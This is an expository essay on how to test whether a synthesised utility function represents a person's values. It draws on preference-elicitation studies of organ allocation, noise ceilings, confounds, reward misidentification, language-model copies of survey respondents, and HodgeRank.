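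Twenty-six people from academic communities finished the survey. Each answered between 17 and 74 questions, about 40 on average, and then ten more that the program picked at random. Zilberstein and colleagues compared each person's last ten answers with the function fitted to that person.

| Tolerance | Agreement, all answers | Agreement without "too close to call" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 75.8% | 80.0% |
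| 0.01 | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| 0.05 | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| 0.1 | 91.2% | 93.6% |

Under the exact standard, a "too close to call" answer counts as a success only if the function gives the two options exactly equal utility, which almost never happens. Leaving out these 12 answers is therefore reasonable, and 80.0 per cent is probably the fairest single figure. It is well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing at random. It is unclear how far it falls below the noise ceiling, which is the highest accuracy any model can reach given how often people contradict themselves.

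Zilberstein and colleagues also looked for patterns that a linear function would miss. Half the participants, 13 people, had explained at least one of their choices in writing. Three language models read these participants' earlier answers and explanations and predicted their held-out answers. The linear function got 82.3 per cent right. The language models got between 64.6 and 73.1 per cent right on their own, and at most 79.2 per cent when they could also see the linear function's weights and its prediction. A hybrid that used the linear function for clear cases and a language model for close ones did no better.

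The gap between 82.3 and 79.2 per cent is modest support for the linear form, since it amounts to four of the 130 held-out questions. The comparison also can't distinguish a person who weighs things linearly from one whose departures from linearity the language model fails to spot. Fitting a curved utility function to the same answers would test the linear form more directly.

After the survey, Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the 26 sets of weights into one utility function and searched for an allocation policy that scores well on it. In simulation, their policy achieved 95 per cent of the utility that perfect foresight would allow, compared with 66 per cent for the current US policy. Those percentages measure how well a policy maximises the function, so they can't show that the function is correct. The held-out questions tested each participant's own function, so they don't directly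 support the averaged one either.

### What the tolerance forgives

The figure of 91.2 per cent is the most impressive in the table and the easiest to misread. It allows a tolerance of 0.1, so the function counts as agreeing with someone who chose option A unless it scores option B more than 0.1 higher. Some tolerance is reasonable because people waver when two options are nearly equal, and ranking such a pair wrongly matters little.

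But 0.1 is a large difference on this scale. With the participants' average weights, it is equivalent to about 4.6 life-years per donor heart, or 18 percentage points of survival on the waiting list. In the example question, the average weights put option B ahead by about 0.08. If a participant with those weights had chosen A, accepting 692 more deaths a year on the waiting list, the function would have wrongly predicted B, but the result would still have counted as agreement.

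A score with a tolerance also needs a baseline. A function that gave every option the same utility would agree with everyone at a tolerance of 0.1 while containing no information about anybody. The 91.2 per cent would be easier to interpret alongside the score of a deliberately uninformative function, such as one with six equal weights, on the same questions. It would also help to know how well one participant's function predicts another's answers. If it predicted them nearly as well as the other participant's own function, the score would mostly reflect what the participants had in common.

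The tolerant figures are more useful for finding where the model fails. If a participant had linear weights and made no mistakes, the algorithm guarantees that the function's errors on questions of this kind would be below about 0.07. No answer should then disagree with the function by more than 0.1, but 6.4 per cent of the clear preferences did. In those cases the participants either contradicted themselves or did not weigh the measures linearly.

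The participants who remained may also have been easier to predict than those who left. Another 22 people gave up after about eight questions on average, and Zilberstein and colleagues removed them from the study. This was reasonable, since eight answers rarely pin down six weights, but the results therefore describe only 26 of the 48 people who started. Some of the others may have been bored. Some may have found that they had no view on how many life-years a fairer system was worth, in which case a synthesis would have to invent one for them. Engagement may also matter, since the 13 participants who wrote explanations had 82.3 per cent of their answers predicted correctly, which implies about 69 per cent for the 13 who didn't.

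### How little ten questions show about one person

Ten questions are too few to show much about how well a synthesised utility function represents one person. Suppose the function gets eight out of ten right. A function with a true success rate of 44 per cent, worse than a coin flip, would do at least that well in about one test in forty, and one with a true rate of 97 per cent would do that badly or worse about as often. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval therefore runs from about 44 to 97 per cent, which covers both a useless function and an excellent one.

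Averaging over 26 people helps to test whether functions of this kind can predict such answers in general. The average score was 75.8 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly seven points either way. But the average doesn't show whom the function fits badly, and most of the differences between participants could be chance. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 16.3 points, and ten-question tests would produce one of about 13.5 points by luck alone, even if the function had the same success rate for everyone.

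If one person's true rate is around 80 per cent, estimating it to within ten points takes about 60 questions. Estimating it to within five points takes about 250, six times as many as it took to build the function. People tire, so a questioner may be able to ask only a few test questions and has to choose them well.

### Choosing the test questions

The advantage of random questions is that the score estimates how often the function would be right on other questions drawn in the same way. However, they are inefficient at exposing a particular error. In the earlier example of the person who chose job B over both A and C, suppose one candidate function gives income a weight of 0.45 and another gives it 0.55. If differences between jobs in income and family time point in all directions equally often, the two functions disagree about only 6 per cent of pairs. Ten random questions would then have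 about an even chance of including none on which the functions disagree.

A single well-chosen question is enough to show whether someone weights income above or below 0.5. The questioner can offer a choice between a job with 70 thousand a year and six hours a week with the family, and a second job with 74 thousand and 5.2 hours. On the scales used earlier, the second job gains a tenth of the income range and loses a tenth of the family-time range, so the person should prefer it if their income weight is above 0.5 and prefer the first job if it is below.

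In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) develop this idea into a theory. They aim for a short set of questions that a robot passes if and only if it has the right values. They define a robot as exactly aligned with a person if its behaviour is optimal under the person's reward function. An approximate version allows the robot to fall short of the best achievable value by at most ε, whatever situation it starts from.

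To build the test, the method works out which actions are best in each situation under the person's reward function. Comparing a best action with a worse one rules out any reward weights that don't rank the best action higher. Most of these comparisons are redundant, and the test leaves those out. In one small world, a robot crosses an island towards a green square worth 50 points, losing 1 point for each white square and 50 for each blue square of water. Two questions are enough here, one to check that the robot prefers reaching the goal to wandering over more white squares, and one to check that it prefers white squares to water.

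This efficiency depends on strong assumptions. The robot must be rational, meaning it always maximises some reward function, and that function must be a weighted sum of the same features as the person's. If the tester can only watch what the robot does, exact verification is impossible, because a robot that acts correctly in a situation today might act differently in the same situation tomorrow.

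The most important assumption here is that the person's reward function is the ground truth. Brown and colleagues make this assumption, and their proofs about exact alignment require the tester to know that function explicitly. They also consider a person who can't write down their values but can compare two courses of action. In that case, a program collects the person's comparisons, estimates their reward function and builds a test from it. With a simulated person in a driving game, the best tests separated aligned from misaligned robots perfectly, and one of them used only six of the 100 comparisons the program had collected. In a pilot study with real people's comparisons, the resulting test was 72 per cent accurate.

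So the method can check whether a machine has adopted a given U_H, but it can't show that U_H is right, because choosing the decisive questions requires the function that is in doubt. Only the search for questions on which rival candidates disagree carries over. A synthesis has many rivals, since each choice of scale, weight or extension that its designers could reasonably have made differently produces another U_H. Asking the person about cases where these rivals disagree tests the choices directly. The score on such questions doesn't measure accuracy in ordinary use, because the questioner has picked the hard ones, so a thorough check also needs some random questions.

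### Right answers from the wrong weights

A function can predict every held-out answer and still have the wrong weights. Suppose that in every question, one job offers both more money and more time with the family, and the person always takes it. A function that gives weight only to income predicts these answers perfectly, and so does one that gives weight only to family time. Yet the income function ranks job A highest among the three jobs in the first section, while the family-time function ranks job C highest.

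*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) proves that the gap between the two goals is general. The paper assumes that the person has a linear utility function and measures error in two ways, as the probability of mispredicting a new comparison and as the distance between the estimated and true weights. If the person never answers wrongly, a moderate number of answers is enough to make the first error small, wherever the questions come from. That number grows in proportion to the number of attributes and to the precision required.

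No such guarantee exists for the weights. If one option in every pair is better in every respect, the answers are the same for all possible weights, so no number of answers can help us estimate them. Someone who puts all their weight on income and someone who puts it all on family time would then get the same estimate, which can't be close to the truth for both.

Choosing which questions to ask closes this gap. Ge and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the weights by asking about constructed pairs, each of which removes at least two-fifths of the remaining range along one dimension. The number of questions grows with the logarithm of the precision, so each further decimal place takes about the same small number of extra questions. If the person sometimes slips, the algorithm repeats each question and takes the majority answer. This removes random slips but not steady biases, such as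 those of the student in the previous section who reversed his preferences in the same direction three times.

Slips can help determine the weights, even when the answers alone would not, if one knows how the slips arise. Many models assume that people choose the worse option more often when the two are nearly equal, and use a fixed formula to relate the size of the gap to the frequency of slips. Under such a model, someone who takes the better job 99 times in 100 sees a larger gap between the jobs than someone who takes it 60 times in 100. This inference depends on the formula, which is an assumption about how the person's wants turn into behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem implies that no amount of correct prediction can confirm such an assumption.

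The heart-transplant study is strong on this point. Its algorithm selected the questions, constructing each pair so that neither option could be better on all six measures. Every answer therefore revealed something about how the participant traded one measure for another. However, the algorithm's guarantee assumes that each participant has a true set of weights. The algorithm would also settle on a set of weights for someone who made up their trade-offs as they went along.

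### Confounds that the test shares

A confound is a feature that happens to vary with the one that matters, so nobody can tell from the data which is responsible. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, give the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options and who, by coincidence, all work in family medicine. A recommender could conclude that the patient values explanations or likes family doctors. If the held-out choices come from the same records, both conclusions predict them equally well.

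Ashkinaze and colleagues designed an experiment to separate such conclusions. They paired moral values, such as justice or not harming others, with superficial features, such as formal or informal language. A language model first saw 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user who always preferred an option with one value and one feature to an option with a different value and the opposite feature. The model then had to predict the user's choice when the features were swapped, so that the user's usual value came with the feature of the previously rejected options.

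Nine models, from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3 families, followed the value in only 30 per cent of cases on average. All nine scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so they were following the style. Forty examples worked no better than five, because each new example contained the same confound. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the average to 33 per cent, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25. Newer, much stronger models may do better, but the problem with the data would be the same for any learner. If Ashkinaze and colleagues had tested the models on more choices with the original pairings of style and value, a model that followed either one would have scored 100 per cent.

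Following the style is less clearly a mistake. The value and the style both explain every choice in the examples, so nothing there favours the value. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the value-aligned option isn't always reasonable, and that they tested a worst case in which the two features always occur together. They also checked their materials with human participants, who matched options to values and styles with 98 per cent accuracy. But those participants already knew which values and styles to look for, so the check doesn't show what people would infer from the confounded examples alone. Saying that a user "really" cares about justice and not about formal language is a normative assumption, though most people would probably share it.

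The heart-transplant survey has a small confound. For each option, the screen showed the survival rate on the waiting list next to the number of deaths a year that this rate implied. The two figures always moved together because the size of the waiting list never changed. Some participants may have been responding to the percentage and others to the number of deaths, and the ten held-out questions can't separate the two because they had the same layout. If the waiting list doubled, the same survival rate would mean twice as many deaths, and the answers don't show which figure participants would then want to base their choices on.

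The remedy in both cases is to write test questions in which the features vary independently. But the questioner has to suspect the confound first, and a person's choices may contain many confounds that nobody has thought of.

### Outside the tested range

Consider two utility functions for someone's week, where x is the number of dinner parties they go to and y is the number of long walks they take:

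U1 = x + y

U2 = x + y − 3 · max(0, x − 1)

The last term of U2 is zero when x is at most 1, so the two functions agree about every week with no more than one dinner party. Each party after the first adds 1 to U1 but subtracts 2 from U2. For a week with two parties and no walks, U1 is 2 and U2 is −1.

Suppose the person's answers follow U2, but every question in the fitting and test sets concerns weeks with at most one party. U1 then fits perfectly and predicts every held-out answer, and more questions from the same range would not reveal the difference. Even if one test question in fifty went beyond that range, U1 could get all of those wrong and still score 98 per cent.

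The error becomes serious when somebody uses the function to choose. An assistant that maximises U1 and can arrange up to five dinner parties will arrange all five. That week scores 5 under U1 but is worth −7 to the person, who would have valued a single party at 1. The maximiser goes outside the tested range because U1 is highest there.

The same pattern appears in systems that learn rewards from people's comparisons. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports learned rewards that had almost no error on test comparisons but produced poor behaviour when a system optimised them. Optimisation drove the system into situations unlike those in the training data, where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low. Noise in the stated preferences and irrelevant features that happened to correlate with the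 true reward both made this worse. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites a simpler case, the video game CoinRun. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so agents could learn to run to the right instead of learning to get the coin.

The heart-transplant study also applies its utility function outside the range of its survey questions. The survey covered gains of 5 to 22 life-years per heart, and the current US policy achieves slightly less, 4.53, in the simulation. The difference is larger when all six measures are considered together. The algorithm that generated the survey's options made the squares of each option's six scores add up to 1, so an option that did very well on one measure had to do poorly on most of the others. The corresponding sum is above 1.5 for both the current policy and the optimised one.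 Participants therefore never had to compare two policies that were this good all round, and Zilberstein and colleagues' evaluation of these policies relies on the assumption that the function is linear. If people care less about extra life-years once the other measures are satisfactory, the held-out questions would not have shown it.

This problem is worse for a full U_H, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, including many that nobody has experienced. The extension step in Armstrong's procedure fills in those numbers, and held-out questions about everyday situations don't test it. A questioner can do better by searching for the outcomes that U_H ranks highest and asking the person about those. In the example, the question "five dinner parties or one?" would immediately show that U1 is wrong. This works for dinner parties because most people can imagine a week with five of them.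 For stranger outcomes, the person may have no settled view, and the answer may depend on the question's wording.

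## How far a person's own answers can serve as the standard

A score on held-out questions compares U_H with what the person said on one occasion. If they would have answered differently on another day, some of the mismatches come from that inconsistency rather than from errors in U_H. The score is therefore hard to interpret until someone has asked the person the same questions again and measured how often they give the same answer, which psychologists call test-retest agreement.

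### The same patients, ten times over

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 such pairs, and participants could complete up to ten sessions in two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice per session in the second. The researchers swapped the patients between left and right and shuffled the order of their attributes, so that participants would judge each case afresh rather than from memory. They analysed only people who had answered at least 300 questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

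In one of the hard pairs, participants chose between two patients. The first would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years. The second would gain twenty years, had no dependants and had waited three. The two also differed in weight and in how much they could work. Participants chose the first patient 52.9 per cent of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of times someone gave their most common answer, so a person who picks the same patient eight times out of ten is 80 per cent stable. Stability was about 99 per cent on the easy pairs. People changed their answers on controversial pairs around 10 to 18 per cent of the time, according to the paper's summary, but the detailed results for the four pairs that really divided participants range from 10 to 14 per cent. Only five of the 52 people in the second study gave the same answer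 every time to all six pairs.

Carelessness explains little of this. In the second study, participants were asked to confirm every choice, and they went back in fewer than 2 per cent of trials. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer. For the pair described above, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual one. Answers varied most when the weights fitted to a person's other choices gave the two patients nearly equal scores.

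This is a problem for anyone who picks test questions on which rival utility functions disagree, because such questions tend to be close calls, where a single answer is least reliable. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated the problem with artificial respondents. When answers were noisy only on close calls, the better of two programs that chose informative questions still learned faster than one that asked at random. When a respondent's preferences changed drastically and there were many attributes, choosing the questions did not help and sometimes did harm.

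Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than models of two different people, which agreed about 74 per cent of the time. A session of 60 questions leaves a good deal open, so even the models of an artificial respondent who followed one fixed rule agreed only 88 per cent of the time. The shortage of questions could therefore account for roughly 12 of the 20 points of disagreement between models of the same person. The rest suggests that a utility function synthesised on Monday would differ somewhat from one synthesised on Thursday, even with the same procedure and questions.

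### The noise ceiling

When a person answers the same question inconsistently, this limits how accurately any model can predict their answers. Suppose they have a stable preference between two options, and each answer departs from it with probability e, independently of every other answer. Two answers to the same question differ when exactly one of them departs from the preference, which happens with probability f = 2e(1 − e), so e = (1 − √(1 − 2f))/2. A model that always predicts the preferred option is wrong whenever an answer departs from it, so its accuracy is 1 − e, known as the noise ceiling.

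| Repeated answers that differ (f) | Departures from the preference (e) | Noise ceiling (1 − e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | 94.7% |
| 18% | 10% | 90% |
| 24% | 14% | 86% |

Boerstler and colleagues found that people departed from their usual answer 10 to 18 per cent of the time on controversial cases. That rate is close to e itself, so it implies a ceiling of about 82 to 90 per cent. Treating it as the share of pairs of answers that differed would wrongly give a ceiling of 90 to 94.7 per cent. Even the 82 to 90 per cent range may be slightly too high, because the usual answer is whichever one happened to come up more often. Somebody who answered ten times by tossing a coin would match their own usual answer 62 per cent of the time on average, although nothing could predict their answers more than half the time.

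The formula also assumes that e is the same for every question, which is clearly false for the kidney cases. Suppose someone never wavers on 64 per cent of the questions and tosses a coin on the other 36 per cent. Their answers differ 18 per cent of the time, as in the middle row of the table, but the best possible accuracy is 82 per cent instead of 90. Independence can also fail, because people who remember their last answer will repeat it, which makes them look steadier than they are and puts the ceiling too high. A bias that pushes every answer in the same direction causes no disagreement, so the formula treats the biased answer as the preference.

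Where the assumptions roughly hold, the ceiling affects how to interpret a score. The linear functions' 80 per cent in the heart-transplant survey might be close to the best possible, if its participants answered as inconsistently as people did about the kidneys. Nobody can tell, because the survey didn't repeat its questions.

A low ceiling on predictive accuracy need not count against U_H. A participant who regards two patients as equally deserving may choose one today and the other tomorrow, and Boerstler and colleagues point out that this can be a consistent strategy. A function that gives both patients the same utility would then be correct, even though no prediction of the participant's choices between them would do better than chance.

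### Changed minds

The derivation fails if the person's preferences have changed. If someone never answers by mistake but changes their mind about 18 per cent of the questions between March and April, the formula puts the ceiling at 90 per cent. But a model of their March preferences can predict at most 82 per cent of their April answers, while a model of their April preferences can predict all of them.

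Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to find out which kind of instability people show. Participants again compared pairs of kidney patients, now described by eight attributes, in three to five sessions about 45 hours apart. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks in at least three sessions. Each session had 60 pairs, and the same six appeared twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer to these six 6 to 20 per cent of the time, more often when the pair involved many trade-offs.

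Keswani and colleagues then divided the participants by whether their repeated answers were more consistent than the median, and whether the models fitted to their separate sessions agreed more than the median. The 147 people who were consistent on both measures used few attributes at the start and relied increasingly on the one that mattered most to them. The 153 who were inconsistent on both used many attributes and kept changing how much weight they gave each one. About a hundred were consistent on only one measure. Those whose answers varied but whose models agreed across sessions seem to have applied a complicated but settled rule inconsistently.

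Keswani and colleagues fitted a small neural network to each person's answers and tested it on answers they had held back. The networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent. Some of this gap is inevitable, since people who contradict themselves have a lower noise ceiling. The change over time is more informative. When the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors for the least consistent group increased with the number of questions since training. The increase was clear for three of the four training sessions and borderline for the other.

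Random slips at a constant rate would not produce that pattern, because a model would then do equally well the next day and the next week. Rising errors suggest that people's preferences had changed or that they had become more careless. Across the whole sample, models from sessions further apart agreed less, but only slightly (the correlation was −0.12). The study lasted about eight days for those who finished it, so it provides little evidence of how far someone's preferences might drift over the years in which a machine could be acting on U_H.

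A questioner can separate slips in answering from changes in preference by repeating questions at two different intervals. Suppose 10 per cent of answers differ when the question is repeated within the hour, and 18 per cent differ when it is repeated two weeks later. Let c be the share of preferences that reversed over the two weeks. Two answers about a reversed preference differ if the person slipped both times or neither time, which happens in 90 per cent of cases. So 0.18 = 0.9c + 0.1(1 − c), which gives c = 0.1. One preference in ten has therefore changed, and slips account for the rest of the disagreement.

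That calculation can't show whether a machine should follow a change in someone's answers. Keswani and colleagues want a machine to follow legitimate changes, such as a judgement that matures with reflection, and to ignore arbitrary ones caused by tiredness or a wandering mind, but they have no test for telling the two apart. Participants who came to rely on a single attribute might have been getting tired, which would make their earlier answers the better guide, or they might equally have been working out what they cared about, which would favour the later ones. Both explanations predict the same choices. Keswani and colleagues conclude that no number of choices is enough to tell which explanation is right, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

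### Whether simple models match people's reasons

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Participants talked through three pairs of patients, two of which came from Boerstler and colleagues' studies. They were also shown five descriptions of how a person might decide, and most gave high marks to giving each attribute a weight and adding up the results, as a linear utility function does. But none of those who favoured this method could name precise weights, and their explanations of particular choices often described a different way of deciding.

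Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise treated an attribute non-linearly. One considered only whether someone had children, not how many, because losing a parent is an enormous harm whether it happens to one child or two. Several ignored differences they thought too small, such as two years on the waiting list, and based their decision on the remaining differences. For others, the importance of one attribute depended on another. For example, dependants mattered only if they were young.

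A linear function can rank patients differently from the person whose values it is meant to represent. Suppose someone thinks that having children is worth five extra years of life, however many children there are. Patient A has one child and would gain 12 years, while patient B has three children and would gain 5. The person chooses A, since both are parents and A gains more. A linear function fitted only to cases involving childless patients and parents of one child would count each child as five years. It would score A at 17 and B at 20, and so rank B first.

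These interviews are good evidence that a linear U_H doesn't describe how people reason, but weaker evidence that it gets their choices wrong. Thresholds and small exceptions may rarely change which patient a person chooses. People's accounts of their own reasoning can also be inaccurate. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, the participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each attribute had influenced them. The ratings fitted choices worst among the people with the steadiest answers. These people said they had considered several attributes, but their choices mostly depended on very few. The difference was only just statistically significant, and it disappeared when people ranked the attributes or described their strategy in words. Still, it counts against treating people's stated reasons as the ground truth and their choices as an approximation of it.

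### When the question creates the preference

Four of the 20 interviewees changed an opinion while explaining their reasons for it. One had said that a patient's ability to work should not matter, but began to take it into account after noticing, while comparing two patients, that it might indicate their quality of life. Two others reversed their view on dependants when the interviewer asked them to justify it. With 20 people and no comparison group, the interviews can't show how often this happens or whether the new opinions lasted. They do show that when people are asked again, more carefully, their answers may reflect opinions that the first question changed.

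This undermines repetition as a check. If the first question creates a preference and the person remembers it, the second answer will match the first. Test-retest agreement will then be high, but it won't show what the person thought before being asked.

Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals are short questions meant to limit this damage. Most of them are never asked. Instead, the procedure estimates how the person would answer, starting each time from the same unaltered person, so the questions can't wear the person down or influence one another. In a long conversation, earlier questions shape the person who answers the later ones, and a skilful questioner could lead the same person to opposite conclusions by different routes.

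Short questions can miss a person's second thoughts. The interviewee who reconsidered the ability to work would have told a one-step questioner that it was irrelevant, and U_H would have included that answer. If the second thought was closer to what they cared about, the method misses it by design. Armstrong's procedure can recover some second thoughts through meta-preferences, such as a wish for one's views to reflect more careful thinking, but only if a short question reveals them.

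A deeper objection is that whoever chooses the hypotheticals also determines the answer. Even short questions about the same issue can frame it differently and get different answers, as the reversals between choices and prices showed. Suppose a questioner asks who should get a kidney first, someone who ruined theirs by drinking or someone who never drank, and the person picks the one who never drank. If the questioner had instead described the same two patients as someone who has overcome an addiction and someone who never had one, the person might have picked the recovered drinker, even though each question takes only a single step.

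Including both kinds of question doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on how many of each there are. Suppose each answer puts one patient ahead by one unit, all answers have equal weight, and the synthesis uses Armstrong's least-energy rule. With three questions about ruined kidneys and one about overcoming addiction, the patient who never drank ends up half a unit ahead. If the questioner reverses those numbers, the recovered drinker ends up half a unit ahead, even though the person's dispositions are the same.

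A defender of one-step hypotheticals can reply that any method has to choose its questions, and that a published list is better than a hidden one. That seems right, and for many preferences the list will hardly matter, because every reasonable wording gets the same answer. But when different wordings get different answers, we cannot use the person's answers to tell which list was correct. Asking them which wording they consider fair only adds another question, whose wording also has to be chosen.

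### Simulated copies

If most of the questions will never be asked, the answers have to be estimated. The obvious way is to use a language model that imitates the person, given a lot of information about them. If the imitation is accurate enough to serve as a standard, it could also answer thousands of held-out questions in place of a tired participant.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran a large test of such copies in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which they have since revised with newer models. An automated interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, asking about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money, and answered everything again two weeks later. A language model then received one person's material and predicted their answers to 150 questions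 from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. Park and colleagues withheld the answers to those questions and removed questions that overlapped with the interview.

| Source of the predicted answer | Agreement with the person's first answers |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Copy built from demographic details | 60.4% |
| Copy built from the interview | 69.4% |
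| Copy built from interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The first version of the study became known for a figure of 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was the copies' accuracy divided by the participants' accuracy in reproducing their own answers, not the share of answers the copies got right. The idea behind this division is reasonable, since it would be unfair to expect a copy to reproduce a person's answers better than the person does. By the same calculation, the best copy in the table scores 92 per cent.

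But predicting the most common answer in the sample, which uses no information about the individual, scores 75 per cent on this scale. A more informative measure is the share of the gap between that baseline and the person's own repeat accuracy that each copy closes. The interview copy closes half of the gap, and the copy built from interview and surveys closes two-thirds.

Dividing by repeat accuracy also means that an imperfect copy can score 100 per cent and a perfect one can score more, because noise affects both of a person's answers but need not affect a copy's prediction. If a person has a 10 per cent chance of departing from a stable preference each time they answer a yes-or-no question, they agree with themselves 82 per cent of the time. A perfect copy would agree with them 90 per cent of the time and so score about 110 per cent, while a copy that was wrong about one preference in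 ten would score exactly 100.

The survey questions often have more than two options, but a similar argument still bounds the noise ceiling. If the person's most likely answer has probability p, two of their answers agree with a probability between p² and p. Repeat accuracy was 79.5 per cent, so the noise ceiling is between 79.5 and 89 per cent, as long as nobody changed their mind in the two weeks. The best copy is 7 to 16 points below that ceiling.

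The copies matched participants' behaviour less accurately than their opinions. In the economic games, a copy built from the interview and surveys was no more accurate than one built from demographic details, and both behaved more like rational maximisers of their earnings than the participants did.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same tendency with different models and different people. Their copies were right 68 to 72 per cent of the time on average across 17 tasks, close to what Park and colleagues report. Yet for most single questions, the correlation between the copies' answers and the people's was below 0.30, and in about half the tasks it was no better than chance. A copy can therefore get most answers right by reproducing what people generally say, while predicting little about how one person differs from others.

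The copies also lacked many of the people's biases. One scenario about a vaccine tests for omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than harm caused by doing nothing. About 45 per cent of people typically refuse the vaccine, but the rate was below 10 per cent for all five models whose results Zhang and Ma report. Some of those who refuse may sincerely believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it. If so, the copy is missing one of their values, though a designer might welcome the change as the removal of a bias. If the synthesis then used the copy's answers both to build U_H and to test it, the test would never reveal that the value was missing.

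## Tests that need no correct answer

Tests that use held-out judgements, repeated questions or simulated copies all compare U_H with something a person has said or might say. Other checks look only at the procedure's inputs and outputs. They don't need a correct answer, which makes them attractive when there may not be one, but the most obvious check of this kind is worthless.

People's preferences can be circular, but U_H's cannot, because U_H assigns a number to every outcome. If U(A) is greater than U(B) and U(B) is greater than U(C), then U(A) is greater than U(C). A program that gave every outcome a random number would also pass a test for circular preferences, and so would the negative of U_H. Designers who report that their synthesis has no contradictions are therefore only describing a result of the format they chose. Checking whether a trader could exploit U_H, as one could exploit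 the students who reversed their preferences between bets, adds nothing, because this kind of exploitation requires circular preferences.

The test has some use when a machine doesn't store U_H but estimates each comparison separately, for example by asking a language model which of two outcomes U_H would rank higher. If those estimates form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, at least one of them is wrong. But the error is in the approximation rather than in U_H itself, so finding it is verification.

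### How much a utility function has to discard

A synthesis that starts from circular judgements has to discard part of them. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) give a method for measuring how much is discarded, now usually called HodgeRank. They designed it for data such as film ratings, where many voters each rate a few of the options, but they note that the "voters" can also be one judge's different criteria.

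The method treats each judgement as an arrow between two options, whose length is the judgement's strength. It then splits the arrows into a rankable part and a cyclic part. The rankable part consists of differences between scores, so a utility function can reproduce it exactly. The cyclic part runs in loops and favours no option overall. The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared strengths add up to that of the original judgements.

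Suppose someone says that A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2, and C beats A by 1. These differences add up to 5 around the loop. Differences between scores must add up to zero around a loop, because it ends at the same score it started from. The least-squares solution therefore removes the 5 by subtracting 5/3 from each judgement.

| Judgement | Stated strength | Rankable part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
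| A over B | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| B over C | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| C over A | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |
| Sum of squares | 9 | 2/3 | 8 1/3 |

The best utility function puts A above B by 1/3 and B above C by 1/3. It accounts for 2/3 of a unit of squared strength out of 9, or about 7 per cent, and it puts A above C although the person prefers C to A.

The finished function doesn't show this. Someone else might say that A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2, and A beats C by 4, which a utility function fits perfectly. When rescaled to run from 0 to 1, both functions give A a utility of 1, B 0.5 and C 0. Jiang and colleagues therefore argue that a ranking is incomplete without a "certificate of reliability", which is the size of the part left over after the fit.

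Armstrong's least-energy rule does the same calculation when all the weights are equal, and the minimum energy is the leftover part. He uses the energy to select a function, but a designer could also report it. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, for example, the sorting robot prefers having a rube in the rube bin to having it in the blegg bin by 20. But it prefers the rube bin to the floor by 12 and the floor to the blegg bin by 12, which add up to 24. The synthesised utility function has a difference of 20.9 between the two bins and leaves out less than 1 per cent of the weighted squared strength, so the robot is a very easy case by this measure.

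How good a fit has to be depends on how many loops the questions form. If the questioner compares only A with B and B with C, there is no loop, so some utility function fits perfectly whatever the person says. When every pair of n options has been compared, judgements with random strengths still have an average fit of 2/n, which is 20 per cent for ten options and 67 per cent for three. The 7 per cent in the example is far below 67, and random answers would fit that badly only about one time in 26, so carelessness is a poor explanation of this person's circle.

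A circle may be inherent in the data rather than a mistake. Jiang and colleagues point out that this can happen even with one person, if that person judges by several criteria. Someone might compare jobs on pay, hours and commute and prefer whichever job wins on two of the three. Job A can then beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, all by the same margin. The rankable part is then zero, so U_H gives the three jobs equal utility, although the person has a definite preference in every pair.

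The method also helps to show where a ranking is unreliable. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer anything in the expensive group to anything in the cheap one. The loops are then mostly triangles of similar items, so the ranking is reliable on a coarse scale but not between neighbours. Longer loops, in which nobody has compared the options on opposite sides, are more worrying because they can cast doubt on the order of widely separated options. For a synthesis, they also suggest which questions to ask next.

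The percentage of fit still depends on how the designer turns answers into numbers. Jiang and colleagues list four ways, including differences between ratings, ratios of ratings, and a record of only which option won. If the person in the example had given only the winners, each judgement would have a strength of 1, the fit would fall from 7 per cent to zero, and A would lose its lead. Answers that don't contradict each other can still fit imperfectly. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with a strength of 1, the fit is 89 per cent, because the steps from A to B and from B to C add up to 2, but the step from A to C is only 1.

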